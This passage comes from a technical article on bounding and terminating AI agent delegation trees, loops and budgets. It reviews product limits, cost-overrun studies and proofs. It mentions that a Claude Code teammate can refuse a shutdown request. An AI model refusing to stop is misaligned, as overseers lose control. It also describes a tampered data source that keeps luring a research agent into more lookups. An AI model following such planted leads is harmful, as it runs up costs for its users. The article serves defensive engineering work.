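Suppose the user asks for a test on a single list and lets the agent choose the length $n$. The agent starts only the chain for that length, so the tree has $n + 1$ agents and every run ends. But nobody can bound the number of agents in advance, because the agent could always choose a larger $n$.

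The root has rank $\omega$ in this case too, since the chain below it could have any finite length before the root chooses one. So the rank alone doesn't distinguish an agent that will start one of these chains from one that will start all of them. A proof that the tree is finite also has to show that the agent starts only finitely many children.

It is less obvious how an agent could choose from all the whole numbers. In the 1970s, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra argued that a program that makes such a choice unaided can't be guaranteed to stop. His argument concerns nondeterminism, where a program has more than one possible next step. Nondeterminism is bounded if the number of possible next steps is always finite.

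This follows from the fan theorem. If each step of a program has finitely many possible outcomes and every run stops, the program has only finitely many possible runs. So if a program with finitely many possible outcomes at each step could produce any whole number, it must also have a possible run that never stops.

For example, a model might write $n$ one digit at a time and finish with a full stop. It can always write another digit instead of the full stop, so it could keep writing digits forever. If the harness cuts the number off after ten digits, every run ends, but then $n$ can't exceed 9,999,999,999.

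An unbounded choice that is certain to end must come from outside the system, as when a user picks a file of any size. In 1986, Krzysztof Apt and Gordon Plotkin studied programs in which choosing an arbitrary whole number counts as a single step. They showed that termination proofs for such programs need ordinals far beyond $\omega$, so natural numbers are not enough to rank the programs' states.

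### What limits on depth and concurrency leave open

A depth limit rules out endless chains of delegation, which meets one of the two conditions in König's lemma for a finite tree. The other condition is finite branching, which a depth limit doesn't guarantee because a root agent can keep starting subagents at depth 1. If a tree with a depth limit is infinite, it must contain an agent that never stops starting subagents. An engineer who already has a depth limit therefore only has to rule out that fault to keep the tree finite.

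A concurrency limit guarantees neither condition. If at most 20 subagents may run at once, an agent can still keep starting new ones forever as others finish. A chain of delegation can also be endless under this limit, because if each agent finishes as soon as it has started its successor, no more than two agents in the chain ever run at once.

A concurrency limit stops an endless chain if every agent waits for its child and the harness counts waiting agents as running. All the agents in the chain then count toward the limit at the same time, so with a limit of 20 the chain can have at most 20 subagents. But agents don't always wait. In one example program for developers, OpenAI instructs the root agent to start separate subagents and then finish its turn without waiting for them.

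### Limits in current products

As of 23 November 2026, Anthropic lets subagents in Claude Code nest three layers below the main conversation by default. The main conversation is the root of the delegation tree, so the tree has a depth limit of 3 and every chain in it is finite. At the limit, the harness normally withholds the tool for starting subagents, and the agent has to do the work itself. A fork, which is a subagent that inherits its parent's conversation and tools, keeps the tool at the limit, but calling it returns an error.

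Claude Code's second default is a concurrency limit of 20 subagents per session. While 20 are running, a request for another fails, with an error message that includes an instruction not to retry. Anthropic states that there is no limit on the total number of subagents in a session, so the defaults don't guarantee finite branching.

Claude Code doesn't enforce the concurrency limit in sessions that use the ultracode setting or when an agent resumes a finished subagent, and some other features start agents under their own limits. These exceptions affect how heavy the load can become at any moment, but not whether the tree is finite, because the limit wouldn't guarantee that even if it always applied.

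The optional turn limit is more useful for this purpose. A subagent that stops after 50 turns has finitely many children, provided nobody resumes it. But users set this limit in a subagent's definition, which an ordinary main conversation doesn't have, so the root needs a separate cap.

In June 2026, OpenAI's *Subagents*, a guide to its coding agent Codex, gave a default depth limit of 1 and a default cap of six open agent threads. Under that depth limit, only the root can delegate, so the tree is finite if the root eventually stops starting subagents. OpenAI advised users to keep the default depth limit unless they specifically needed recursion. It warned that a higher limit could turn broad instructions into "repeated fan-out", and that the cap on open threads would not remove the risks to cost and predictability.

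By 3 September, OpenAI had published a new list of Codex settings that includes a cap on open threads but no depth setting. OpenAI doesn't say there whether a fixed depth limit still applies, so users can't tell from the list whether delegation chains in Codex must end.

The June guide also describes an experimental tool whose branching is finite but unbounded. Codex reads a table from a file and starts one subagent per row, so a table with 5,000 rows produces 5,000 subagents. By default, each subagent has 30 minutes to finish.

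OpenAI also lets developers use delegation in their own applications. In the Responses API, an interface through which programs call its models, up to three subagents can be active at once by default, not counting the root. As of 22 November 2026, OpenAI states that there is no fixed limit on depth or on the total number of subagents, so neither of König's conditions is guaranteed. Developers can instruct the model, for example, not to delegate unless the user asks, but it may not comply. For its separate Agents API, OpenAI documents a default limit of six concurrent subagents and mentions no other limit on the tree.

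*Nested sub-agents and authentication*, from the documentation of the open-source AI assistant OpenClaw, gives a default depth limit of 5 as of 25 October 2026. This is also the highest value a user can set, so every chain of delegation ends. Each agent can have at most five active children by default, which OpenClaw describes as preventing "runaway fan-out from a single orchestrator". The limit only partly prevents this, because once the five children have finished, the agent can start five more, and can keep doing so.

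OpenClaw's optional timeout does more to limit branching. The example configuration limits a subagent's run to 900 seconds, and the subagent can start only finitely many children in that time. Setting the timeout to 0 disables it. The timeout applies to runs that another agent starts, so it doesn't stop the root agent from starting children forever.

The database company ClickHouse has a beta feature for delegation in its tool for building agents. As of 27 May 2026, ClickHouse's *Subagents* lists four limits:

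- a depth of five;
- ten subagents listed for each parent;
- 50 different subagents loaded for one run;
- 100 "expanded subagent configurations" for one request.

The depth limit rules out endless chains. The others limit how many kinds of subagent are available, but a parent with a single subagent on its list could still call it a thousand times without exceeding any of these limits. ClickHouse also has an option that lets an agent start copies of itself, so a large tree may need only one kind of agent.

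The table compares the default limits:

| System | Depth | At the same time | Total | Condition guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, November 2026 | 3 | 20 per session | No limit | No endless chain |
| Codex, June 2026 | 1 | 6 open threads | None stated | No endless chain |
| Responses API, November 2026 | No fixed limit | 3 in the whole tree | No fixed limit | Neither |
| OpenClaw, October 2026 | 5 | 5 active children per agent | None stated | No endless chain |
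| ClickHouse, May 2026 | 5 | None stated | None stated | No endless chain |

None of these defaults guarantees finite branching, although models usually stop delegating when they have what they need. A low limit on the total number of subagents could block useful work, since a user with 5,000 rows to check may want 5,000 subagents. A concurrency limit lets such a job finish without overloading the machine or the model service, but it doesn't end a job that should have stopped.

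### How large a permitted tree can be

A depth limit can allow an enormous tree even if every agent does stop. If each agent above the depth limit starts 20 children, a limit of 3 allows

$$1 + 20 + 400 + 8{,}000 = 8{,}421$$

agents, including the root. A limit of 5 adds levels of 160,000 and 3,200,000 agents, for a total of 3,368,421. If each agent makes only one model call, at a price of one cent, the first tree costs 84.21 dollars and the second costs 33,684.21 dollars.

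The same calculation for other numbers of children gives:

| Children per agent | Depth 1 | Depth 3 | Depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 156 | 3,906 |
| 10 | 11 | 1,111 | 111,111 |
| 20 | 21 | 8,421 | 3,368,421 |
| 100 | 101 | 1,010,101 | 10,101,010,101 |

In the trees with 20 children per agent, about 95% of the agents are at the greatest depth, so reducing the depth limit from 3 to 2 would shrink the tree from 8,421 agents to 421. Halving the number of children to 10 instead would leave 1,111.

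Claude Code's default depth limit is 3, and its limit of 20 applies to all the subagents running at once in a session. The second limit doesn't restrict how many children each agent starts in total. If each agent started 20, the tree would have 8,421 agents, and its subagents could run 20 at a time. If each subagent ran for a minute, the whole tree would take about seven hours, or longer if parents counted toward the limit while waiting for their children. If each agent started 1,000 children, one after another, the same depth limit would allow 1,001,001,001 agents.

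OpenClaw limits the number of active children per agent, so the number of agents active at once can grow with depth. The defaults allow up to 3,906, including the root. A user can raise the per-agent limit to 20, which would allow all 3,368,421 agents to be active together if the hardware and the model service could support them.

These are worst cases, and most real trees are likely to be much smaller, since an agent splitting up a small task will rarely find 20 subtasks to delegate. The worst case still matters to whoever pays, because the number of children may depend on material that neither the user nor the model controls.

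### A data source that keeps suggesting topics

In September 2026, the security company Forcepoint published a simulation in which an AI research assistant queried a source that an attacker had tampered with, SC Media reports. Every answer included further topics that seemed related to the question. The agent kept going because its instructions were to investigate related topics.

Without other limits, the agent made 500 tool calls at a simulated price of two cents each, or $10 in total. Forcepoint had capped the demonstration at 500 calls, so this number doesn't indicate where the agent would have stopped by itself. Jyotika Singh, the Forcepoint researcher who described the work, said costs could keep growing in a real deployment without such a cap.

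A second agent had a budget for calls, a limit on recursion depth and a "circuit breaker", a program that stops the run when it detects too many branching tasks. It made one tool call and cost two cents. Because Forcepoint applied all three protections together, the comparison doesn't show which were necessary. The protected agent may also have stopped before finishing its research, so its low cost doesn't show that it was useful.

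The simulation counted tool calls instead of subagents, but a similar source of endless topics could make a delegation tree grow without limit. If a root agent started one subagent for each suggested topic, it would start infinitely many. If each subagent instead queried the source and delegated the next topic to another subagent, the chain would never end. A depth limit would end the chain, but it would not stop the root agent in the first case from starting more subagents.

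The number of lookups grows much faster when a source returns several topics at a time. Suppose it returns five new topics for each one the agent looks up, and the agent follows all of them. The first lookup leads to 5 more, then 25, then 125, for a total of 156. The next round would bring the total to 781, so an agent with a cap of 500 calls would reach it during that round.

Forcepoint used a simulated lookup instead of a live website, and said it had not yet seen this kind of attack in the real world. The simulation is evidence of what an unprotected agent can do, but not of how often this happens. It also shows that a model can fail to stop even when every step is sensible. Following up a related topic is reasonable for a research assistant, so the fault is visible only in the total number of lookups.

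Limits on individual requests can miss the problem for the same reason. As an agent rereads its growing history, the cost of a turn rises from about a tenth of a cent at the start to about 50 cents by turn 100, according to an estimate SC Media quotes from OWASP, an organisation that publishes lists of common software security risks. No single request is large enough to trigger a limit, but many long sessions together can cost hundreds of dollars.

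### Adding a limit on the total

A harness can keep the tree finite by counting every subagent it starts and refusing further requests after a fixed number. With a maximum of 200 subagents, the tree has at most 201 agents, whatever its shape. This one limit satisfies both of König's conditions, because a tree of 201 agents cannot contain an endless chain or an agent with infinitely many children.

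Users of Claude Code could add a count like this themselves. Anthropic lets them attach a script that runs before a tool call and can block it, and a script in the general settings also covers calls by subagents. The script could keep a running total of requests for subagents and block any after the 200th. It would have to count simultaneous requests one at a time, since otherwise two could both count as the 200th. Agents started by other features would need a separate count.

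When branches share a total, one branch can use all of it. In a review of ten repositories, the subagent for the first might start 190 others, leaving none for the other nine repositories. The harness can prevent this by dividing the total among the subagents, as with any other conserved budget.

Alternatively, the harness can limit how many children each agent starts over its whole run. One branch then can't use up the agents available to another, but the bound on the tree is much looser. A lifetime limit of 20 children per agent with a depth limit of 3 still allows 8,421 agents. To guarantee a total of at most 201 with the same depth limit, the harness would have to allow only five children per agent, for a maximum of 156 agents. Six children per agent would allow 259. An agent with six independent files to hand out would then have to group them, even if the rest of the tree were almost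 empty.

Refusing requests to delegate makes the tree finite, but an agent can repeat a refused request forever. The harness therefore also needs to limit the number of turns each agent takes, including the root.

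## Resources that do not strictly decrease

A budget, or a cap on the total number of subagents, guarantees that delegation terminates if every new agent reduces the remaining amount by at least some fixed quantity and nothing increases it again. In practice, the remaining amount may stay the same, shrink by ever smaller steps, or rise when someone refills it. Even a sound rule fails if the harness doesn't accurately track how much the agents have used.

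### Permissions that can only narrow

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes a system with a security rule that a subagent never gets more power than its parent. Each agent has a scope, which lists the resources it may use, the types of action it may take, the classes of data it may see and the combinations of actions it must avoid. When an agent delegates, the harness combines the agent's scope with a scope for the subagent's role, keeping only the permissions that appear in both and all the prohibitions from either.

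Combining a scope with itself leaves it unchanged. If an agent may read 12 folders and its subagent's role permits the same 12, the subagent may read all 12. An agent that passes on its whole task can therefore start an endless chain in which every agent can read the same 12 folders.

Muruaga proves that an agent's "blast radius", the set of resources it could still affect, never grows from parent to child:

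$$BR(p_i) \subseteq BR(p_{i-1})$$

The symbol $\subseteq$ allows the two sets to be equal. This is enough for the theorem's purpose, which is to contain the damage if an attacker takes over a subagent, but it does not limit the length of a chain. Muruaga also writes that budget ceilings "can only decrease" along a chain, though the proof requires only that they never rise.

In a well-founded ordering, a sequence that never rises eventually stops changing. A scope with 12 folders can lose a folder at most 12 times, so in an endless chain all agents below some depth have the same folders. The harness therefore only needs to limit the delegations that leave the folders unchanged. Suppose it allows at most three of these in a row, and every agent needs at least one folder. A chain then contains at most 11 delegations that remove a folder and 12 × 3 = 36 that don't, or 47 in total.

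Muruaga's system also has a simpler repair, a maximum delegation depth that the agents can't change. The number of levels left falls by one at every delegation, whether or not the permissions narrow.

### Amounts that shrink towards zero

A budget can fall at every delegation without ever reaching zero, because the positive fractions are not well-founded. This happens if the root agent starts with one dollar and every agent spends half of what it receives and passes the rest to a single subagent.

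A fixed minimum charge prevents this, and a harness gets one automatically if it records budgets in whole units. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) uses whole numbers for every budget, such as cents for money. The software in *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) counts in hundred-thousandths of a dollar. A one-dollar budget is then 100,000 units, and if each agent spends half its budget, rounded up, and passes on the rest, the seventeenth agent spends the last unit.

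If a harness rounds each price to the nearest cent, it records a call that costs 0.4 cents as free, so an agent can make such calls forever without lowering its recorded budget. Rounding up avoids this but ends some runs early, since a budget of 100 cents then pays for 100 of these calls instead of 250.

A fixed minimum cost per agent is enough to guarantee that a finite budget runs out, but it isn't necessary. Suppose the first agent costs 1 cent, the second 1/2 cent, the third 1/3 cent and so on. The costs approach zero, but their sum grows without limit, so any finite budget eventually runs out, though it may take a very long time. A budget of 10 cents pays for 12,366 agents, and a budget of 20 cents pays for more than 272 million.

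### Budgets that someone refills

If a harness gives a failed subagent a fresh budget for each retry, the remaining budget goes back up. Khan points out that a retry loop costing a few cents per attempt can add up to thousands of dollars before anyone notices. At 5 cents per attempt and one attempt a minute, the loop costs 72 dollars a day.

Allowances that reset have the same effect. Khan's examples of cost controls include a monthly budget in the project paperclipai and a proposed cap on the cost of each message in another project, nanobot. A budget of 50 dollars a month limits how fast an agent spends, but an agent that resumes work every month can spend 600 dollars a year for as long as the allowance continues. A cap per message does not limit the total if messages keep arriving.

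A finite number of refills does no harm to termination. To prove this, rank the whole system by the pair (refills left, budget left) in lexicographic order. If an attempt has 20,000 tokens and the harness allows two retries, a run might go through the values

$$(2, 20000) > (2, 9000) > (2, 1000) > (1, 20000) > (1, 4000) > (0, 20000) > \dots$$

Spending lowers the second number and a refill lowers the first, so the pair always falls and the run must end.

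If there are at most $k$ refills and none raises the budget above $B$, the run uses at most $(k+1)B$ tokens, or 60,000 in this example. If a person chooses the size of each refill at the time, the run still ends, but nobody can state the total in advance.

If refills are unlimited, no count of remaining refills decreases, so the budget can go from 20,000 to 0 and back to 20,000 forever.

The count of refills must cover the whole delegation tree, because limits set per agent multiply with depth. If each agent may try a subtask up to five times and a task passes through three delegations, the subtask at the bottom can run 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 times. With five delegations, it can run 3,125 times.

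Talluri and colleagues remove the problem by charging every retry to the parent's original budget. Similarly, Zhu and Wang prove that repeated messages, restarts and recoveries in their system never raise the total above the amount first granted.

### Agents with an income

An agent that earns money could refill its own budget. Some of the infrastructure for this already exists. Khan describes a payment service, ATXP, that rejects an agent's requests when its wallet is empty. Zhu and Wang describe a marketplace for agents, EpochX, that sets aside a bounty for each task, lets agents delegate budgets to other agents, and pays the bounty when the work is accepted.

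If an agent has an income, running out of money stops it only until the next payment. Suppose an agent starts with $10 and each job costs $2 in model calls. If a job pays $1.50, the balance falls by $0.50 each time and the agent can't afford an eighteenth job. If a job pays $2.50, the balance rises, and the agent can continue for as long as it finds work. If the pay varies, the balance may fall only on average, which gives a weaker guarantee of termination.

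Payments between agents in the same delegation tree do not undermine the termination guarantee, because they leave the tree's total balance unchanged and the agents' model calls still reduce it. Only money from outside the tree can increase the total.

The harness can avoid the problem by counting total spending instead of the current balance. If it halts the whole tree once the agents have spent 100 dollars since the start, income can't postpone the halt, because earning money doesn't reduce the total spent. The same limit covers retries, monthly allowances and top-ups. The owner can still raise the limit, but only finitely many times if the run is to end.

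### Agents that spend the same allowance

A limit on spending works only if the harness records spending correctly, which is harder when agents run in parallel. In one of Khan's experiments, three agents shared a budget of 60 units. Each agent checked that its estimated cost of 31 was within the budget, called Claude Haiku 4.5, and then recorded the actual cost of 23. All three checked before any recorded a cost, so all three calls went ahead and the total was 69.

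This happened in all 30 trials. The trials were almost identical because Khan had turned off the model's random sampling, so they show how the fault arises but not how common it is.

Two changes kept spending within the limit:

- The harness reserved 31 units before each call, in a step that no other agent could interrupt. Only one of the three agents could then make its call.
- The harness divided the budget between the agents. With 20 units each, none could afford its estimated cost. With a budget of 100, each received 33 units and all three finished, at a total cost of 69.

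Khan wrote the budget-splitting software in Rust, a programming language whose compiler rejects any program that reuses a budget after giving it away. A correctly written Python counter also stayed within the limit, but with Rust, programmers learn that they have reused a budget before the program runs.

Faulty records of this kind can multiply spending many times over. Suppose a budget is 60 and each call costs 20. Each agent reads the balance, makes a call, and writes back the balance it read minus 20:

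1. Agents A and B both read 60. A makes three calls and takes the balance to 0. B then finishes its first call and writes 40, which erases A's record.
2. Both read 40. A makes two calls, and B then finishes one and writes 20.
3. Both read 20, and each makes one more call.

The two agents have made nine calls with a budget for three.

Even so, the calls must end if each one finishes. The balances form a tree in which each balance an agent writes is a child of the balance it read. Balances fall by 20 along each path, so no path has more than three steps. Agents can read a balance only until the next one replaces it, so each balance has finitely many children. By König's lemma, the tree is finite. The lemma gives no maximum number of calls, because that number depends on how many agents read each balance.

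Machines that lose contact with each other face a stricter limit. Suppose two machines share one remaining unit of budget, which has been assigned to neither. Zhu and Wang prove that no rule can let either machine spend the unit without consulting the other and also prevent both from spending it. Each machine has the same information whether the other is idle or not, so if both receive a request, both approve it. The harness must therefore assign the unit to one machine in advance, and the other may have to wait.

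### Crashes and lost replies

A finite budget can become unlimited if crashes reset it. If a harness saves the balance only at the start of a run and restores it after every crash, a task that always crashes the harness gives the agents their full budget back each time. The argument from König's lemma doesn't apply here, because the saved balance can be restored any number of times.

Careful records don't fully solve this, because a reply can get lost. Zhu and Wang give the example of a grant for two payments, divided equally between workers A and B:

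1. B makes its payment.
2. A sends a payment request, but the reply never arrives.
3. The controlling software stops waiting, assumes that A has failed, and refunds A's share. B spends it.
4. A's original payment goes through.

The workers have now made three payments from a budget meant for two. If every payment were refunded because its reply was lost, the budget would never run out. Waiting longer before the refund doesn't help, because a missing reply can mean either that the request failed or that it is slow.

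Zhu and Wang solve this by holding the money in reserve while the outcome is uncertain. Every paid action must pass through a gateway, a trusted service that records which requests it has accepted. Suppose an agent has $500 and wants to place an order for at most $120. The system saves a reservation for $120. It then moves this money into quarantine, saves that change, and only then sends the order. The gateway accepts each order at most once, and if the same order arrives again, it returns the earlier result.

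The accounts then develop as follows, depending on the outcome:

| Event | Available | Reserved | Quarantined | Spent | Written off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 500 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| System saves the reservation | 380 | 120 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| System prepares to send the order | 380 | 0 | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| Outcome: receipt for 90 dollars | 410 | 0 | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| Outcome: proof that no order took place | 500 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
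| Outcome: no reply | 380 | 0 | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| Outcome: administrator gives up on a reply | 380 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 120 |

Every row adds up to 500. A sixth category, which is empty here, holds money in transit from one agent to another.

No matter how much time has passed since the system sent the order, it can return the full 120 dollars only after the gateway has permanently blocked the old request and then certified that it never accepted that request.

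If the system crashes while the money is only reserved, it can safely return the money because its records show that it hasn't sent the order. If it crashes after moving the money into quarantine, it keeps the money there even if it never sent the order. Zhu and Wang accept that this can tie up money needlessly, because it ensures that the system never overspends.

Their proof assumes, among other things, that agents can't bypass the gateway and that the gateway enforces the maximum charge. Their tests are small and involve no language models. They searched every state of a model with two units of budget and two actors and found no overspending, but the double payment appeared once they allowed refunds after a timeout. They also built a prototype, which passed ten test scenarios in which they forcibly killed its processes nine times. The prototype can't transfer budget between separate stores.

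A bound on spending doesn't guarantee that the agent stops. If the gateway certifies that an order never took place, the accounts return to their starting values. The agent can keep placing orders that fail this way forever without spending any of its 500 dollars.

The harness therefore needs a second budget that it never refunds. For example, it could allow 50 attempts and deduct one for every order, whatever the outcome. Counting the tokens the model uses to place each order would also work.

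### The 63 reported overruns

Zhu and Wang cite Khan's collection of 63 production overruns as evidence that agents exceed their budgets in practice. Khan searched the GitHub issue trackers of 21 established open-source projects for terms such as "budget", "runaway" and "infinite loop". Each project had either a setting for limiting costs or an issue about excessive spending.

From 167 candidates, Khan kept 110 entries:

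- 63 reports by users of cost overruns with reproducible symptoms;
- 28 cases in which a project's maintainers acknowledged that a budget control was missing or broken;
- 14 requests for a budget feature;
- 5 borderline cases.

The collection shows that overruns recur in independently developed software. Because Khan chose the projects partly for having such problems, it does not show how often overruns happen, and Khan makes no claim about frequency. The collection also leaves out closed products and incidents that nobody reported publicly.

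A second person classified the entries independently and agreed with the first in 89% of cases, but that check used different categories from the four above, so it doesn't directly confirm the number 63. The dates are also inconsistent, because Khan attributes 109 of the entries to searches in the summer and autumn of 2025 but lists 15 entries from 2026.

In a separate check, Khan read 186 issues from 20 popular agent projects, which were not filtered for budget problems, and found 63 possible cases across 12 projects. The match with the other count of 63 is a coincidence. Only one person classified these cases, and fewer than half had evidence from the full discussion.

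Retry loops are the largest group in the main collection, with 27 of the 110 entries. Eleven entries involve agents that delegate to several others. These counts are rough, because two people who sorted the entries by cause agreed only moderately.

The largest single loss was about 2,150 dollars. Another user reported spending 235 dollars in four days on Claude Code, in a loop involving compaction, which shortens an agent's history to make room for more. The developers fixed that fault within two days of the report.

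## Agents that call one another in loops, resume or wait

The proofs so far assume that each agent starts once, works and stops. In practice, an agent may call one above it in the chain, a finished subagent may resume, and agents may send one another messages. A run can then go on forever even if it involves only two agents.

### Unrolling a cycle

Suppose a coder agent writes a fix and passes it to a tester agent. If a test fails, the tester calls the coder, which writes another fix and passes it to the tester again. A diagram of who calls whom has two agents with an arrow in each direction, so it isn't a tree. But one can unroll it into a tree by drawing an agent again each time it starts work:

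```
coder (1st time) ── tester (1st time) ── coder (2nd time) ── tester (2nd time) ── ...
```

This chain never ends if the tests never all pass, which can happen even if both agents work sensibly. The coder's first fix might break the login page, its second might break the payment page, and its third might restore the first version.

What happens when the tester calls the coder depends on the harness:

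- If the harness starts a new copy of the coder, the chain gets one level deeper with every call, and a depth limit ends it.
- If the coder stopped after passing on its fix, the harness can set the same coder working again. The number of agents stays at two and the depth never rises.
- If the coder is still waiting for the tester's verdict and can't take another request until it arrives, both agents wait forever.

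In the second case, limiting the number of agents doesn't guarantee termination. A cap of 200 subagents, for example, doesn't limit how many times those agents can run.

The quantity to count is activations. An activation begins when the harness sets an agent working by starting it, resuming it or delivering a message it must handle, and ends when the agent finishes or goes idle. An activation's parent is the activation that triggered it. By König's lemma, as before, the tree of activations is finite if each activation triggers finitely many others and no chain of activations is endless.

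### Resumption and messages in Claude Code

When a Claude Code subagent reaches its turn limit, Claude can resume it, according to Anthropic. If each resumption resets the turn count and the parent resumes the subagent whenever its output is marked as partial, the subagent can continue forever, even though there are only two agents and the depth is 1. The concurrency limit doesn't prevent this, because the harness skips that check when an agent resumes a finished subagent.

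Subagents can also message one another if Claude named them when it started them, according to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*. The guide mainly covers agent teams, an experimental feature that users must turn on. Each teammate is a separate Claude Code session with its own mailbox, and teammates message each other directly. A teammate with nothing left to do goes idle but keeps running and can still receive messages.

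Suppose two teammates each have instructions to acknowledge every message they receive. A single message could start an endless exchange, because every acknowledgement is also a message. Limits on depth and on the number of subagents would not stop the exchange, because neither teammate starts another agent.

A user's script can also create a loop. Anthropic lets users run a script when a teammate is about to go idle, and the script can send feedback that keeps the teammate working. If the script requires a test to pass and the test never can, the teammate never goes idle unless some other limit stops it. The lead agent can ask a teammate to shut down, but the teammate can refuse. A person can stop the teammate directly.

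### Limits that end a cycle

The table shows which limits would end the exchange between the coder and the tester if the harness keeps setting the same two agents working:

| Limit | Does it end the cycle? |
|---|---|
| 200 agents in total | No, because there are only two |
| Depth of 3 | No, because the depth stays at 1 |
| 20 agents at the same time | No, because the two agents take turns |
| 50 turns per activation | No, because each activation can be short |
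| 200 activations in total | Yes, if each activation ends |
| A fixed number of tokens in total | Yes, if every activation uses at least one |

If a harness allows 200 activations of at most 50 turns each, the total is at most 10,000 turns. A token budget also works for cycles without changes, as long as a resumed agent continues with its remaining tokens instead of getting a new budget.

A ranking function can also show that a cycle ends, and its value doesn't have to fall at every call. Suppose the harness allows three revisions and lowers the number remaining only when the tester sends work back to the coder. An endless exchange between them would lower that number infinitely often, but it can fall at most three times.

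The same argument works for any finite set of agents if no call raises the number and every cycle contains a call that lowers it. Let there be $n$ agents, and let the number start at $R$. Between two calls that lower it, no agent can occur twice, since the agents between the two occurrences would form a cycle in which the number never falls. Each such stretch therefore contains at most $n$ activations. There are at most $R + 1$ stretches, so a chain contains at most

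$$n(R + 1)$$

activations. For two agents and three revisions, the maximum is eight. The number of activations in the whole tree also depends on how many others each one sets off.

### Agents that wait for one another

Agents are deadlocked if each is waiting for another and none can continue. For example, the coder might be waiting for the tester's verdict while the tester waits for the coder to explain its fix. The delegation tree is finite and neither agent is calling its model, but the user never gets an answer.

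Limits on tokens, turns or activations can't end a deadlock, because waiting agents use none of these. The harness needs either a time limit or a rule about which agents may wait for which.

One such rule lets each agent wait only for agents that started after it. This prevents deadlock because the waiting agent that started last can be waiting only for agents that aren't themselves waiting. If every agent that isn't waiting eventually finishes, that wait will end. Repeating the argument shows that every wait among a finite number of agents ends. Parents that wait only for their own children satisfy the rule, because a child always starts after its parent.

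The rule forbids a subagent from asking its parent a question and waiting for the reply, although such questions are often useful. The subagent can instead return the question as its result, and the parent can answer by resuming it. This avoids the deadlock but lets the two agents activate each other in a cycle, so the harness has to limit how many questions the subagent may ask.

Tasks can cause the same problem as agents. In a Claude Code team, no teammate can claim a task until the tasks it depends on are complete, so if two tasks depended on each other, no teammate could ever claim either. A harness can prevent this by letting each task depend only on tasks that already existed when an agent created it.

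A concurrency limit can produce a deadlock. Suppose at most 20 agents may run at once, parents count towards this limit while they wait, and the harness queues further requests. If 20 running agents each request a child, no child can start until a parent finishes, and no parent can finish until its child finishes. Claude Code returns an error instead of queueing the request, so the parent can do the work itself.

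A timeout ends a wait whatever its cause. For example, the harness could return an error to the waiting agent after ten minutes. But if the coder and the tester both responded by repeating their requests, they would return to the same deadlock every ten minutes, so the harness must limit retries too. A timeout can also cut off a slow agent that would have finished.

If a run is limited to 10,000 turns in total and each turn to ten minutes, including any waiting, the run must end within 100,000 minutes, or about 69 days. A deadline for the whole run can give a much shorter bound, and it ends both loops and deadlocks.

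### Finding unbounded cycles in source code

A cycle is harmless if a limit covers it, so an inspector has to look for both the cycle and any limit on it. IAL-Scan (IAL stands for "infinite agentic loop"), the tool that Hou and colleagues ran on 6,549 agent projects, does this in several steps.

1. It translates each project into a common description of model calls, tool calls, loops, retries and delegation, whichever of eight agent frameworks the project uses.
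2. It builds a graph of how these can lead to one another. The graph includes connections that the framework makes in the background, such as passing a message from one agent in a group chat to the next.
3. It finds every group of points in the graph that can all reach one another, and every point that leads straight back to itself. These are the possible cycles.
4. It keeps the cycles that an agent can enter and that repeat something costly or make the stored history grow.
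5. It discards a cycle if an effective limit covers it.
6. A language model then reviews the remaining candidates and can discard those that look harmless. It can't add any.

A limit on one part of the loop is not enough for the fifth step. Suppose an evaluator keeps sending work back to an agent that may take at most five turns each time. The limit ends each of the agent's activations, but the evaluator can still send the work back forever.

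IAL-Scan found 340 candidates in 264 projects, and the language model reduced these to 74 reports. Hou and colleagues confirmed 68 of the reports by hand, across 47 projects. Fourteen of the 68 confirmed loops were conversations between several agents with no limit on turns. The other six reports were false alarms, in which the cycle had a limit that was hard to see in the code, such as a framework's default of three iterations.

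Therefore, 68 of the tool's 74 reports were correct, a precision of 91.9%. Two of the tool's own designers independently made the first judgements and agreed on 94.6% of the reports.

At least 47 of 6,549 projects, or 0.7%, contain unbounded loops. IAL-Scan may have missed others, which its precision doesn't measure. To look for misses, Hou and colleagues reviewed extra alerts from a coding agent and from a language model that read files one by one, and found seven more unbounded loops. They ran these two methods only on the 264 projects where IAL-Scan already had candidates, not on the other 6,285.

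The last step can also discard real loops. When Hou and colleagues repeated the whole analysis twice, the tool reported only 64 and then 60 of the 68 confirmed loops, although the candidates were the same each time. The original run may also have discarded some real loops.

The 0.7% figure is therefore a lower bound for these projects. It can't be extended to agent systems in general, because the collection contains only public Python projects that use one of the eight frameworks and have at least one GitHub star.

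### The accounting agent

Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) describes a loop that ran out of control. An accounting agent made more than 15,000 API calls (requests to another program's service) in less than an hour, which cost about $50,000 and disrupted business transactions. Help Net Security attributes the case to the latest AI Risk and Resilience report from Mandiant, Google's security consultancy.

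These figures imply that the agent made more than four calls a second, at about $3.30 each. A $100 spending limit would have stopped it after about 30 calls, or about seven seconds.

In a company blog post, *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, Churchill (2026) attributes the incident to a corrupted empty value that the agent found while checking a financial company's ledger. A formatting tool failed on the record, and the agent kept trying to correct it. Churchill credits these details to the same report, but the post links to only one account of the incident, Help Net Security's article, which doesn't include them. They are therefore less certain than the number of calls and the cost.

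Churchill calls the loop "recursive", but neither account mentions subagents. The case is evidence that an agent's own run can get out of control. If each pass through such a loop started a subagent, that would be enough to make the branching infinite.

Monitoring alone would probably have been too slow. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (March 2026) recommends alerts for sudden spikes in the ratio between a model's input and output, but a loop that repeats similar calls might not change this ratio. Even with an immediate alert, a person who took ten minutes to respond would have stopped the agent only after it had made about 2,500 calls and spent about $8,300.

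### Whether a cycle ends with a good answer

A cap on rounds guarantees that a cycle ends, but the last answer may be no better than the first. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* proves that its loop of a writer agent and a critic agent ends, but only tests experimentally whether the drafts converge.

An earlier version of the project claimed to prove that repeated revision converges. It treated each round of revision as a contraction, an operation that brings any two drafts closer together by at least a fixed factor. Repeating a contraction leads towards a single fixed point, so the changes between drafts would eventually become as small as one liked. The paper withdraws the claim because no such factor has been proved for language models, which can also return different text for the same input. Even if the drafts had converged, the result could have been a wrong answer.

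The paper measures the change from one draft to the next as

$$d_t = 1 - \cos(e_t, e_{t-1}),$$

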